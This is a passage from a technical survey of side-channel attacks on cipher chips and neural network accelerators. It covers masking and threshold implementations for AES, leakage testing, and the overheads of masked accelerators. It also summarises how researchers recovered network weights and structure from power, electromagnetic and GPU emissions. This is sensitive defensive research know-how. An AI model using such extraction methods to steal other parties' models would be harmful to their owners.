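| Masked, scheme by Oswald and others | over 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Masked, scheme by Akkar and others | over 1,000,000 | 130,000 |

The Oswald scheme had a mathematical proof, but the proof assumed that each signal takes only its final value. Masking protected the register, which switches once per clock cycle, but attacking the S-box took only 20% more traces than without masking. Moradi, Mischke and Eisenbarth later broke another masked AES circuit with six times the traces needed for a comparable unprotected one.

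### Threshold implementations

Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen (2006) proposed threshold implementations, in which no block of logic receives every share of a value. Whatever glitches occur inside a block, they can't depend on the value itself. For an AND gate with three shares of each input, the blocks are:

- z1 = x2y2 XOR x2y3 XOR x3y2
- z2 = x3y3 XOR x1y3 XOR x3y1
- z3 = x1y1 XOR x1y2 XOR x2y1

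Together, z1, z2 and z3 contain all nine products, so the result is correct. The block for z1 never receives x1 or y1, the block for z2 never receives x2 or y2, and the block for z3 never receives x3 or y3.

The output shares must also be evenly distributed, because the next gate relies on random inputs, but this gate's output shares are uneven. When both inputs are 0, they have 16 possible sharings. Seven of these give the output shares 000, and three each give 011, 101 and 110, whereas an even distribution would have four of each. Nikova and her co-authors proved that no three-share AND gate meets all the conditions, but found a suitable three-share circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers, an operation many AES S-boxes use. Where no such circuit exists, designers can add fresh random bits.

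### Domain-oriented masking

Gross, Mangard and Korak (2016), in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*, use only two shares and control the timing instead. In their design, called domain-oriented masking, the chip adds r to each product across shares and stores the result in a register until the next clock cycle. The value that leaves the register already includes r, so the final gate can't glitch to x1 AND y. The design needs an extra clock cycle for each layer of multiplications.

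A scheme published in 2024 replaced the register with a delay line to save that cycle. Moradi (2026), in *Postponing the Glitches is not Enough*, showed that it still leaks. A delay line passes on every change at its input, including the early wrong value, only later, whereas a register passes on only the final value.

### Order and noise

The order of a mask is the number of internal signals an attacker can observe together without learning anything about the secret. Two shares give at most first-order protection, and three at most second-order. Domain-oriented masking needs d + 1 shares for order d, while a classic threshold implementation of a multiplication needs 2d + 1.

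An attacker can defeat a first-order mask by looking at the spread of the measurements instead of their average. Suppose a chip handles both shares of x at once and uses one unit of power for each share that is 1. If x is 1, the chip always uses one unit. If x is 0, it uses either none or two. The average is one unit in both cases, but the average of the squares is 1 when x is 1 and 2 when x is 0. Vaudenay stresses that the proofs for threshold implementations cover attacks on the average power of a single circuit, but not attacks that use a non-linear function of the traces, such as this one.

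Such attacks are very sensitive to noise. The attacker in effect multiplies d + 1 noisy measurements, so the number of traces needed grows roughly as (σ/δ) to the power 2(d + 1). The table gives this factor without constants.

| Noise relative to signal | No mask | First-order mask | Second-order mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 400 | 160,000 | 64 million |

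Masking therefore multiplies the benefit of noise but adds little on a chip with almost no noise, so designers combine it with hiding. In a noise-free simulation by Gross and his co-authors, a second-order test detected leakage from their first-order design within 100 traces.

Masking also cannot replace a scan defence, because scan readings have no noise. An attacker who has found the cells holding the two shares can read both in one scan-out and XOR them to recover the unmasked value.

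### The cost of masked AES

The figures below are for AES with a 128-bit key and exclude the random number generator. Each round uses 20 S-boxes, 16 for the data and four for the round key, so the random bits per round are 20 times the random bits per S-box. For the last row, *Smooth Passage with the Guards* (Gigerl, Klug and colleagues, 2024) reports the random bits per round directly. The figures for the threshold designs come from Gross and colleagues, and the area in the fourth row is an estimate.

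| Design | Order | Area (gates) | Clock cycles | Random bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold implementation, 2011 | 1 | 11,000 | 266 | 960 |
| Gross and colleagues | 1 | 6,000 | 246 | 360 |
| Gross and colleagues | 2 | 10,000 | 246 | 1,080 |
| Threshold implementation, 2015 | 2 | 14,900 to 18,600 | 276 | 2,520 |
| Gigerl and colleagues | 2 | 102,000 | 51 | 320 |

The last design is ten times the size of the second-order one by Gross and colleagues, mainly because it has 20 S-boxes working in parallel instead of one. Its S-boxes are about the same size, with 4,300 gates each compared with 4,500. The design by Gigerl and colleagues takes roughly three times the area and five times as many cycles as the unmasked iterative AES circuit used by Yang and colleagues, although the two groups used different manufacturing processes. Adding secure scan to that unmasked circuit had an overhead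 of 1.3%.

A table in *RS-Mask* (2019) lists a 170% increase in area for a first-order threshold implementation over an unprotected AES. This would make the threshold design 2.7 times as large, or 1.7 times if the table's percentages are ratios. They may be ratios, because the table also lists 347% for a second design that the text describes as 3.5 times the area of the unprotected one.

Generating random bits also takes chip area. Gigerl and colleagues use Trivium, the stream cipher that Valea and colleagues used to encrypt scan data. One Trivium circuit takes 5,200 gates and supplies 64 bits per cycle. That is enough for their design because its S-boxes use shares of unrelated data bytes as random bits, a technique called changing of the guards. Without it, the chip would need 7.5 such generators and its total area would rise from 116,600 to 142,100 gates.

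Random number generators can also fail. Wegener and Moradi (2018) warn in *A First-Order SCA Resistant AES without Fresh Randomness* that a poor one could undo an otherwise secure design. Their AES design needs no fresh random bits during encryption.

Masked AES is also getting faster. Google's OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, includes a first-order masked AES that takes about 50 cycles per block. *Compact and Low Latency First-Order AES Implementations with Low Randomness* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents first-order designs that take 31 and 40 cycles.

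### What the security claims rest on

Evaluators usually test masked hardware for leakage by recording one set of power traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then comparing the averages at each moment. They divide the difference between the averages by its standard error to get a t-value. If the t-value is above 4.5 or below −4.5, they conclude that the power use depends on the data.

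Gross and colleagues ran this test on a simulation of their circuit with a million noise-free traces. Their first-order design passed the first-order test, and their second-order design passed the first- and second-order tests. Gigerl and colleagues ran the test on a programmable chip and found no first- or second-order leakage in 100 million traces. When they turned off the random number generator and set the extra shares to zero, 100,000 traces gave t-values in the hundreds, which showed that their equipment could detect a leak.

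Passing the test means that any leak is too small to show in that number of traces. By the error formula above, a test with 100 million traces would miss a difference in average power smaller than about a thousandth of σ. The test also doesn't show how many traces an attacker would need to find the key. Moradi points out that the flawed delay-line scheme came with leakage test results that may have given false confidence.

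Formal verification can cover every combination of signals the attacker might observe, but it soon becomes too slow as the circuit grows. Gigerl and colleagues' software took a day and a half to confirm that a single S-box was second-order secure. When they tried to verify a complete round, the software ran for 55 days without a conclusive result. They verified parts of the round separately, and for the full ten rounds they relied on the leakage test.

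Published proofs have also turned out to be wrong. In 2019, other researchers found that a multiplier in a faster S-box by Gross and colleagues leaked at second order. A direct repair would raise the number of random bits the S-box needs from 84 to 104, but a redesign by Gigerl and colleagues needs only 78. *Guarding the First Order* (2023) presents three AES designs that need no fresh random bits, with proofs of first-order security. In June 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues reported a flaw in one of these designs in *A Note on the Security of Changing of the Guards*. When the chip combines the outputs of several S-boxes, the reused random bits can cancel out and expose a value that depends on the secret. The researchers proposed a repair but withdrew it in November because its security argument needed further checking.

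## Masked and shuffled neural network accelerators

After a series of attacks recovered weights or network structure from a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, researchers built masked neural network accelerators, measured their overhead and attacked them using real power traces. No scan defence has been through all three steps on an accelerator.

### Weights from power and radiation

In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues describe the attack that began this line of research, which they published in 2019 as CSI NN. They held an electromagnetic probe near microcontrollers, small processors that carry out one multiplication at a time, and ran networks on known random inputs. They recovered each 32-bit weight one byte at a time, as in an attack on an AES key. They needed about 200 traces to identify the correct value, and could use the same traces for all four bytes.

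Like the scan attack, this one works through the network layer by layer. A copy of a four-layer network reached 60.87% accuracy, compared with 60.90% for the original. A copy of an image classifier with three convolutional layers reached 78.11%, compared with 78.47%. The traces also revealed the networks' structure, because each neuron appeared as a separate burst of activity and each type of activation function had its own timing.

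An attacker may not need to be near the chip. In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues attacked a network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and two customers who shared one would also share its power supply. The attacker's circuit sends a pulse down a chain of buffers. When the neighbouring circuit draws more current, the voltage dips and the buffers slow down, so the number of buffers the pulse passes in a given time indicates power use.

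This monitor needed 25,000 traces to recover weights, while an oscilloscope connected to the board needed 400. Both figures come from a favourable set-up, in which the researchers ran 256 copies of the victim's multiply-and-add unit to strengthen the signal and started the monitor at the same moment as the victim.

In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University attacked a commercial accelerator, Google's Edge TPU. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* explains that they compared the radiation the chip emitted while running the network's first layer with 5,000 recordings of possible first layers, made on an identical chip. They used the best match to choose 5,000 recordings to try for the second layer, and continued this way layer by layer. They recovered the layer details with 99.91% accuracy and reported the weakness to Google.

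Those details describe the network's structure, not its weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy or get the weights some other way. But power attacks on weights usually assume the attacker already knows the structure, which this attack could supply.

### Attacks on GPUs

A GPU runs hundreds of threads at once, and their signals overlap. BarraCUDA, an attack published in 2025, still recovered weights from an NVIDIA Jetson, a small GPU module for robots and cameras, but needed millions of traces.

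In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Tensor Cores of a newer Jetson, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in large networks, and needed far fewer traces. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, so 16 registers change together and all depend on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues predicted the summed power use of all 16 registers, which is closer to what the probe picks up than the single thread BarraCUDA modelled. They report an average of 300,000 traces for this method in one place and 100,000 in another. When they also combined measurements from three moments at which the same weight was multiplied by other inputs, recovering one weight took about 10,000 traces.

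The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. Each result depended on four weights, so the attacker set three of the four inputs to zero and guessed one weight at a time. An attacker who couldn't choose the inputs would have to guess all four weights, or 32 bits, at once.

That trick doesn't work on a language model, which converts each word into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. Horvath and colleagues still detected leakage from one, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop GPU, using an antenna a metre away behind a pane of glass. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and tried 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth in the three cases they show. They don't consider the attack practical yet.

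Both GPU attacks worked on early layers, and BarraCUDA's target had random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested in simulation whether such results carry over to trained networks. They added noise until a simulated attack on a randomly weighted network matched BarraCUDA's success rate of about 86% of the first layer's weights from 12.24 million traces. With the same noise and number of traces, an attack on a trained version of the network recovered 34% of the first layer's weights and less than 2% of the second's. One reason is that this attack had to rely on its own earlier weight estimates, including wrong ones, whereas the simulation with random weights had supplied the true earlier weights at every step.

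The result may not hold for the newer attack, since the noise estimate comes from BarraCUDA's weaker method. Qaiss and colleagues also found that a thief who has only the early layers needs much less training data to rebuild the rest. They studied 16-bit floating-point numbers but suggest that integer networks may be easier to attack. Most published defences protect integer or one-bit networks.

### Splitting a weighted sum

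A masked cipher splits a secret into shares whose XOR is the secret, because ciphers combine data mostly by XOR. A neuron multiplies and adds, so the natural shares for a neural network are numbers that sum to the original value. If the chip splits each input into two random-looking shares and processes them separately, the attacker's predictions no longer match any value inside the chip.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and inputs 5 and 4. Its sum is 2 × 5 − 3 × 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The table shows two runs with different random shares.

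| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Random shares of the inputs | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Remaining shares | 2 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Weighted sum of the random shares | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Weighted sum of the remaining shares | 2 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −5 | 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 |
| The two sums added | −2 | −2 |
| ReLU on each sum, then added | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The weighted sum is correct in both runs, but applying ReLU to each share separately gives 3 in one run and 2 in the other, when the correct answer is 0. The chip has to determine whether the total is negative without ever computing the total. Comparing two numbers raises the same difficulty, because it requires finding the sign of their difference. So does max-pooling, a step in many image networks that keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values.

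The signs of the shares can also leak the weights. Suppose a pixel has value 200 and the random share r is between 0 and 255. The other share, 200 − r, is negative for only 55 of the 256 possible values of r, or 21% of the time. For a pixel with value 50, it is negative 80% of the time. If the chip multiplies the share by a weight of −1, the sign flips, so the average power used by the sign bit reveals the weight.

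Cipher arithmetic avoids this because it wraps around. If the chip subtracts modulo 256, then 200 − r takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, and so does any other pixel value minus r. But the modulus must be large enough to cover every possible sum. With a modulus of 16 representing −8 to 7, the total of −2 appears as 14, which the chip can convert back, but a total of 12 would be misread as −4.

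Making masked shares as wide as the final sum takes away much of the benefit of low-precision arithmetic. A sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights, as in Google's TPU, needs 24 bits, so each 8-bit input becomes two 24-bit shares. Keeping the shares narrow saves hardware but exposes their signs.

A convolutional network also applies each filter to hundreds of different inputs in one image, whereas AES uses each byte of a round key once per block. Each use of a filter gives the attacker another measurement of the same weights, as Horvath and colleagues showed.

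### Hiding one bit: MaskedNet

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) presents the first neural network hardware designed to resist power analysis. The hardware runs a binarised network, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1 and can be stored as one bit. The network recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. A tree of adders on an FPGA adds up to 1,024 numbers at a time. The masked version sends the random shares through the tree first and the remaining shares afterwards, which roughly doubles the running time.

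A binarised neuron outputs only the sign of its sum. To find the sign, the chip adds the two 19-bit shares from the lowest bit upwards and keeps only the carry, which it masks with a fresh random bit at each step. The last carry gives the sign, split into two XOR shares. Other circuits then convert these shares into additive shares for the next layer.

The output layer must find the largest of ten scores. Suppose the chip holds score a as a1 + a2 and score b as b1 + b2. It computes a1 − b2 and a2 − b1, neither of which contains both shares of the same score. Their sum equals a − b, so the chip can pass them to the same sign circuit. If a is 7, held as 3 + 4, and b is 5, held as 9 − 4, the two differences are 7 and −5, which add up to 2, so a is larger.

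The adder tree works on ordinary numbers, so it has the sign leak. Dubey and colleagues used hiding against this leak, computing the sign bit in balanced logic, but after 40,000 traces they could still tell a 0 from a 1.

Without masking, their attack on the adder tree identified four weights at once after about 45,000 traces. In later tests, an attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random number generator was off, and the same kind of attack failed with 100,000 when it was on. But a second-order attack, which uses the squared measurements, broke the activation function with 3,700 traces, so masking multiplied the number of traces needed by less than 20. The test board has very little noise, so attacking a real product should take more traces.

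Logic on an FPGA consists mainly of lookup tables, small memories that store a logic function's outputs. Masking raised the number of lookup tables from 20,296 to 55,508 and the number of flip-flops from 18,733 to 33,290, a 2.3-fold increase in their combined total. Clock cycles per image rose from 3,192 to 7,248, also a factor of 2.3. The abstract gives a 2.8-fold increase in latency, which doesn't match the cycle counts.

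### Masking every gate: BoMaNet

In *BoMaNet*, the same researchers (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) then removed the need for hiding by using XOR shares throughout and building each addition from masked AND gates, as in a cipher. Each bit of an addition needs three such gates, and each gate uses a fresh random bit, so one 20-bit addition takes up to 60 random bits.

Their network has 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer and needs 2.84 million additions to recognise one digit. Masking those additions takes about 170 million random bits, compared with 3,600 bits to encrypt a block with the first-order masked AES by Gross and his co-authors.

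The design has a single adder, which takes 100 clock cycles to deliver a masked result. The next addition for the same neuron can't start until that result is ready, so the chip works on 101 neurons in rotation. This keeps the slowdown to 3.5%, but the chip has to store 101 running totals. This storage accounts for nearly two-thirds of the added circuitry, and the masked adder for only 14%. The combined count of lookup tables and flip-flops rose from 2,958 to 17,457, or 5.9 times the original.

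Dubey and colleagues note that BoMaNet's area multiplied by its running time is about 100 times MaskedNet's. Most of this gap existed before masking, when BoMaNet's one-adder design already had 68 times the area-time product of MaskedNet's parallel design. Dubey and colleagues attribute the gap to masking every operation, but masking raised BoMaNet's product 6.1 times, only slightly more than the 5.2 times rise from MaskedNet's mixture of masking and hiding.

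In a leakage test with 2 million traces, BoMaNet showed a leak only at the start, when the chip loads pixels that the attacker already knows. Collecting the traces took a week because each image takes 122 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that collecting 100 million traces, as AES designers do, would take about a year. With 50 times fewer traces, the smallest leak a test can detect is about seven times larger relative to the noise.

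They also found no second-order leak in a million traces of the whole design, but didn't treat this as evidence of second-order security. When they tested 32 copies of a masked AND gate at a lower clock speed, a second-order leak appeared within 500,000 traces, as theory predicts for two shares.

### Changing the network: ModuloNET

A network's owner can retrain it to make it easier to mask, whereas a designer can't alter AES, because the other party has to decrypt the result. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained binarised networks to work with wrap-around arithmetic, so that their additive shares have no sign bit to leak. This lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% on handwritten digits and by less than 1% on two standard sets of small colour images.

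The hardware uses additive shares for the weighted sums and XOR shares for activations and comparisons, and includes circuits that convert between them. Its AND gates use domain-oriented masking. The researchers proved the new masked circuits secure against first-order attacks, even when glitches occur. A leakage test on a million fixed-input and a million random-input traces detected no leakage. They also built a masked convolutional network with max-pooling.

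The design takes about as long per image as BoMaNet and uses roughly 40% less circuitry. The abstract lists 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer lookup tables, but the introduction swaps the two figures. Either way, the masked circuit is 3.6 to 3.7 times the size of BoMaNet's unmasked version.

### A test chip, and masking in software

FPGAs show that a design works but give little information about the area and energy use of a finished chip. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presents a manufactured chip for low-power devices such as health monitors. The chip uses a threshold implementation to protect both the weights and the user's data, since a health monitor's readings are private.

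*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a chip that occupies 0.159 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process and runs at 125 MHz. Masking raised its area by 64% and its energy use to 5.5 times that of an unprotected design.

Devices without an accelerator can mask the computation in software. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, designed masked versions of the operations in a network and proved that they stay secure when combined. Their masked networks ran about two to five times slower. Software masking adds no circuitry, but a processor's registers can mix shares in ways the program's author doesn't see, so the security depends on the processor.

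*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists a masked accelerator for fixed-point arithmetic, in which weights and inputs have several bits. Masking these inputs is no harder in principle, because each share can still be multiplied separately by an unmasked weight. The extra overhead comes from the wider shares and from ReLU. A binarised neuron computes only the sign of its sum, while a ReLU neuron must also output a masked copy of the sum if it is positive and a masked zero otherwise.

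### Shuffling neurons

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) adds light shuffling to a fully masked network. The masks stop first-order attacks, and the shuffling makes second-order attacks harder without adding a third share.

Shuffling suits neural networks better than it suits AES, because a layer can have a thousand or more neurons and the chip can compute them in any order. If a chip computes 1,010 neurons one at a time in random order, the neuron under attack falls in a given time slot once every 1,010 runs on average. By the arithmetic used earlier for AES, an attacker who watches a single slot needs about a million times as many traces, compared with 256 times as many for AES. An attacker who adds up the power over all the slots needs about 1,010 times as many, compared with 16 times as many for AES.

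Shuffling is less useful on a parallel accelerator, which computes many neurons in the same cycle and so has fewer slots to shuffle. Fetching weights in random order also disrupts the steady stream from memory that such chips rely on. A shuffle with less overhead picks a random starting neuron and then proceeds in order. It gives the same protection until the attacker learns to recognise the starting point in a trace, after which it gives none. The 2026 survey also lists a design that shuffles at several levels at once.

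Desynchronisation varies the timing of a computation instead of its order. GPUs do this by accident, because their schedulers don't run each group of threads at exactly the same moment every time. Horvath and colleagues compensated by averaging each trace over three to five clock cycles. Deliberate desynchronisation would have to spread the work over many more cycles to make much difference.

### What masked inputs leave exposed

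BoMaNet masks the data but not the weights. Its weight memory is the same size in the masked version as in the unmasked one, so the chip reads each weight whole, and the power used for reading depends on the weight's value. An ordinary power attack can't easily exploit this leakage, because the weight is the same in every run and nothing in the trace varies with the attacker's guess.

A profiled attack could recover the weights. The attacker first records an identical chip processing known weights, then looks for the recording that best matches the victim's traces. *Guess My Weight* (2026) applies this method to floating-point weights. Dubey and colleagues left profiled attacks on MaskedNet to later work and excluded them from ModuloNET's security claims.

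The usual leakage test wouldn't reveal such a leak either, because the weights are the same in its fixed-input and random-input traces, so any signal that depends only on the weights cancels out. Horvath and colleagues ran a second test on their unprotected GPU, comparing a fixed weight with random ones. A masked accelerator should have to pass both tests. Splitting the weights into shares as well would prevent the leak, but the chip would have to compute four products for every multiplication, as in a masked AND gate, and add fresh random numbers to the results.

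Independent researchers have also tested these designs very little. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, knew of no attacks on networks with side-channel protection other than the designers' own. Outside researchers have attacked masked AES for two decades and have repeatedly found leaks in designs that had passed their designers' tests.

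### Comparing the overheads

The table gives figures for each masked design relative to an unmasked one. The ModuloNET figure is an estimate based on BoMaNet's unmasked circuit. The last two rows repeat figures for masked AES from the previous section.

| Design | Order | Area | Time or energy | What the area figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 1, with hiding | 2.3× | 2.3× the cycles | lookup tables and flip-flops |
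| BoMaNet | 1 | 5.9× | 1.04× the cycles | lookup tables and flip-flops |
| ModuloNET | 1 | about 3.6× | about the same as BoMaNet | lookup tables and flip-flops |
| Maji and colleagues' test chip | threshold design | 1.64× | 5.5× the energy | logic and memory |
| Athanasiou and colleagues' software | masked software | none added | 2 to 5× the time | not applicable |
| AES, first-order threshold implementation | 1 | 1.7× or 2.7× | not compared | gates |
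| AES by Gigerl and colleagues | 2 | about 3× | about 5× the cycles | gates |

BoMaNet and ModuloNET allow the fairest comparison, since they mask the same kind of network to the same order on the same kind of chip. MaskedNet's area is lower partly because it reuses one adder tree for both shares, which takes longer, so the product of area and time is a better measure. That product is 5.2 for MaskedNet, 6.1 for BoMaNet and about 16 for the AES design by Gigerl and colleagues, but the AES design resists second-order attacks and the networks don't.

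The test chip's 64% and the much higher FPGA figures measure different things. Maji (2022) notes in slides on the chip that its figure includes the memory, while two of the designs in the comparison counted only lookup tables and flip-flops. Masking doesn't change the weight memory, so the percentage increase is smaller when memory makes up more of the chip. If two-thirds of a chip were memory, as in the core of Eyeriss, and masking multiplied the rest by 5.9, the whole chip would grow by a factor of only 2.6.

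### The same ratios on a data-centre chip

Every design in the table runs a small network. Potluri and Koushanfar found that nearly two-thirds of the published attacks and defences concern hardware that computes one step at a time, although commercial accelerators work in parallel. Nobody has built a masked version of a large accelerator, but the TPU's dimensions allow a rough estimate.

Each of the TPU's 65,536 units multiplies an 8-bit input by an 8-bit weight. A simple multiplier forms 64 one-bit products to do this. If masking splits the input into two 24-bit shares, and the multiplier keeps only the lowest 24 bits of each result, it forms 164 one-bit products per share, or 328 in total. That is about five times as many, so the chip would need roughly five times the multiplier hardware to keep its speed.

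Multipliers and adders take up 7.4% of the core on Eyeriss, so making them five times larger would increase the core's area by about 30%. The increase would be larger on a chip with a greater share of its area in arithmetic, and the wider shares used in masking would also need wider registers.

The supply of random bits depends on the kind of masking:

| | Additive shares, as in ModuloNET | XOR shares, as in BoMaNet |
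|---|---|---|
| What needs fresh random bits | 256 inputs per cycle | 65,536 additions per cycle |
| Random bits for each | 24 | 72 |
| Random bits per cycle | 6,144 | 4.7 million |
| Trivium generators, at 64 bits per cycle | 96 | 73,728 |
| Gates for the generators | 0.5 million | 383 million |

The figures in the first column are based on each masked input serving all 256 neurons that the array computes together. The array's flip-flops take up 26 million gates. Half a million gates is under 2% of that, while 383 million is about 15 times as many. Gate-by-gate masking works on a one-adder design but couldn't be scaled up to an array this size.

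Masking ReLU would add less overhead than its difficulty suggests. The array does 65,536 multiplications per cycle but finishes only 256 sums, so it needs 256 masked ReLU circuits. If each took 5,000 gates, they would add about 1.3 million gates. A sign circuit like MaskedNet's uses one random bit for each bit of the sum, so 256 of them would need another 6,144 random bits per cycle.

Energy would probably be the larger obstacle. If arithmetic accounts for half of an accelerator's power and masking multiplies that half by 5.5, the factor for the test chip, the whole chip would use 3.25 times as much energy for the same work. Data-centre chips already run close to the limits of their cooling, so a masked chip would have to run at about 31% of its unmasked speed, and the operator would need about three times as many chips.

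An owner with thousands of accelerators in a guarded building can defend against outsiders with less overhead than masking adds. Horvath and colleagues point out that metal shielding would stop the attack from a metre away without any masking. Shielding does much less against someone who can open the case and place a probe on the chip, such as the buyer of a camera or drone, or the operator of a rented data centre. The small network in a camera or drone may be able to tolerate the two- to sixfold overhead of masking. The data centre operator, however, would be running another company's weights on chips too large to mask at that overhead.

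## Why defences wait for a demonstrated attack

Masking a large accelerator could triple its energy use, so no designer would add it without a strong reason. Even a scan defence of a few thousand gates takes engineers time to design and verify. Potluri and Aysu, who published a scan attack on neural networks, wrote that secure scan, mode reset or output swapping might stop the attack, but that designers would have to adapt these defences to accelerators and accept the overheads. They predicted that "unless the attacks are shown, the defenses will be omitted to avoid the overheads."

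They based this on two other kinds of attack on networks, one that uses only a network's inputs and outputs and one that measures power or radiation. In both cases, they wrote, discovering the weakness had led people to apply existing defences. If they are right, defences should appear in the record soon after the attacks they counter. But defences against scan attacks on cipher chips often appeared before the attacks.

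### Smart cards before 2004

The idea of disabling a secure chip's test circuits is about a decade older than the published scan attacks. In *Scan Design and Secure Chip*, Hély, Flottes and colleagues (2004) trace the practice of blowing fuses after the production test to a 1993 patent and describe it as widespread among smart-card makers. They also cite design rules from 1991 that say a cipher chip should never give access to partly encrypted text. Yang, Wu and Karri later read such text from the scan chain to find a DES key.

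Yang and colleagues list two more precedents, both from 1999. A paper on tamper-resistant smart cards recommended leaving the scan chains unconnected once a chip had passed its tests. IBM engineers described a cryptographic coprocessor for S/390 servers that kept the flip-flops holding secrets on a separate scan chain, which only the manufacturer could use.

Hély and colleagues, who worked at STMicroelectronics and a laboratory in Montpellier, presented their scan-chain scrambler in July 2004, three months before the DES attack appeared. They started designing it without a demonstrated attack, having already worked out roughly how one would go. An attacker would shift out the registers' contents at several moments during an encryption, compare the results to find the cipher's registers, and reconstruct the key from the values in those registers.

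Thieves used scan chains before researchers had published an attack. Yang and colleagues describe hackers reading keys out of satellite television receivers this way, citing a 2002 guide to satellite TV testing. Yet *Scan design called portal for hackers* (Goering, 2004) reports that in October 2004 Karri, one of the leading researchers on the subject, knew of no real attack that had used scan chains.

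### The industry's reaction

Goering's article appeared in the trade newspaper EE Times the week Karri and his co-authors presented the DES attack at a conference. Srivaths Ravi of NEC considered the weakness well known but welcomed the independent analysis. Erik Jan Marinessen of Philips objected that an attacker couldn't find out which pins operate the scan chains on an up-to-date security chip.

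Rohit Kapur of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported that a few customers had refused to use scan for security reasons. Most of the concern came from makers of financial products such as smart credit cards, and Kapur didn't consider it mainstream. Kapur proposed putting encoding and decoding circuits at the ends of the scan chain. This would need support from the makers of design tools and test machines, which Kapur expected only if the requirement became mainstream.

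Potluri and Aysu's claim therefore fits most of the chip industry in 2004 but not the smart-card makers. In a survey that Goering cites, 82% of custom-chip designers had used scan in their latest design. Most of them had no secret key to protect. Many also needed the test port to diagnose failures, so Ravi doubted that other manufacturers could disable it as smart-card makers did.

Karri also warned that scan could expose secrets other than keys. The article's example is a filter, a circuit that multiplies inputs by fixed coefficients and adds the products. A company might work hard to find good coefficients, and a competitor could then read them out through the scan chain. A neuron does the same arithmetic, with weights as the coefficients, so the warning applied to neural networks 17 years before Potluri and Aysu demonstrated the attack. Nobody seems to have published a scan defence for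 neural networks in response.

### Power analysis and the first network defences

Power analysis better fits the claim that defences wait for a demonstrated attack. Kocher and his co-authors had already used it on real products before publishing it in 1999, so manufacturers couldn't dismiss it as theoretical. In June 2000, a speaker at the smart-card industry's Eurosmart conference presented a survey of leakage attacks and countermeasures, which Hély and colleagues cite. Many masked and hidden designs followed.

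Defences for neural networks also followed a published attack, but the evidence is weaker. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues published their electromagnetic attack in 2019. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu released MaskedNet the same year, BoMaNet in 2020 and, with other colleagues, ModuloNET in 2022. Aysu also co-wrote the 2021 paper that cites the response to power attacks as evidence. This sequence shows that researchers design defences soon after an attack appears, but not that chip companies adopt them, since these designs ran on FPGAs and the one manufactured chip was a research prototype.

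One defence for accelerators came before most of the attacks. In *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators*, Isakov, Bu and colleagues (2018) wrote that nobody had yet explored the theft and protection of models on hardware devices. They proposed disguising the data with a method that uses less power than encryption, along with countermeasures against timing leaks. The paper is only a partial exception to the pattern of defences following attacks, because it also illustrated how an attacker could obtain a model by probing the memory, measuring side channels or choosing inputs. Potluri and Koushanfar list the defence's overhead as "low power", without a figure.

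The table puts these cases side by side. "None found" means that the literature cited here contains no example.

| Target and leak | Defences before the published attack | Published attack | Defences afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher chips, scan | fuse patent (1993), IBM's restricted chain (1999), scan scrambling (July 2004) | October 2004 | secure scan and mode reset, 2005 |
| Cipher chips, power | none found | 1999 | survey of countermeasures by June 2000, threshold implementations from 2006 |
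| Networks, memory probing | none found | 2018 | in the same paper |
| Networks, power and radiation | none found | 2019 | masked designs from 2019 |
| Networks, scan | none found | 2021 | none found |

### Scan defences for accelerators since 2021

The last row had not changed by 2024, when a survey by Potluri and Koushanfar found no scan defence for neural network hardware. Nobody had tested whether the cipher defences work there. They listed both as open problems and thought them more urgent because chip companies were considering scan tests for installed chips. Potluri also co-wrote both published scan attacks on neural networks, so the subject has depended heavily on one researcher. Of the more than 130 papers the survey covers, 54% concern side channels, and scan attacks fall into a mixed group that makes up 27%.

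No scan defence built or measured for an accelerator appears to have been published since. Researchers have continued to design secure accelerators, but for other threats. *SeDA* (2025) and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) both present chips that protect data in external memory. They assume that an attacker can't observe the chip's internal state, and they exclude power and electromagnetic attacks. The 2026 paper justifies the assumption as consistent with earlier work on secure computing. A scan chain is meant to make a chip's internal state observable, so the assumption is safe only on a chip that already has a scan defence.

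Commercial accelerators may have protection that nobody has written about. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, the section on chip security describes open debug ports as a route for stealing data or planting malicious code. It lists general remedies:

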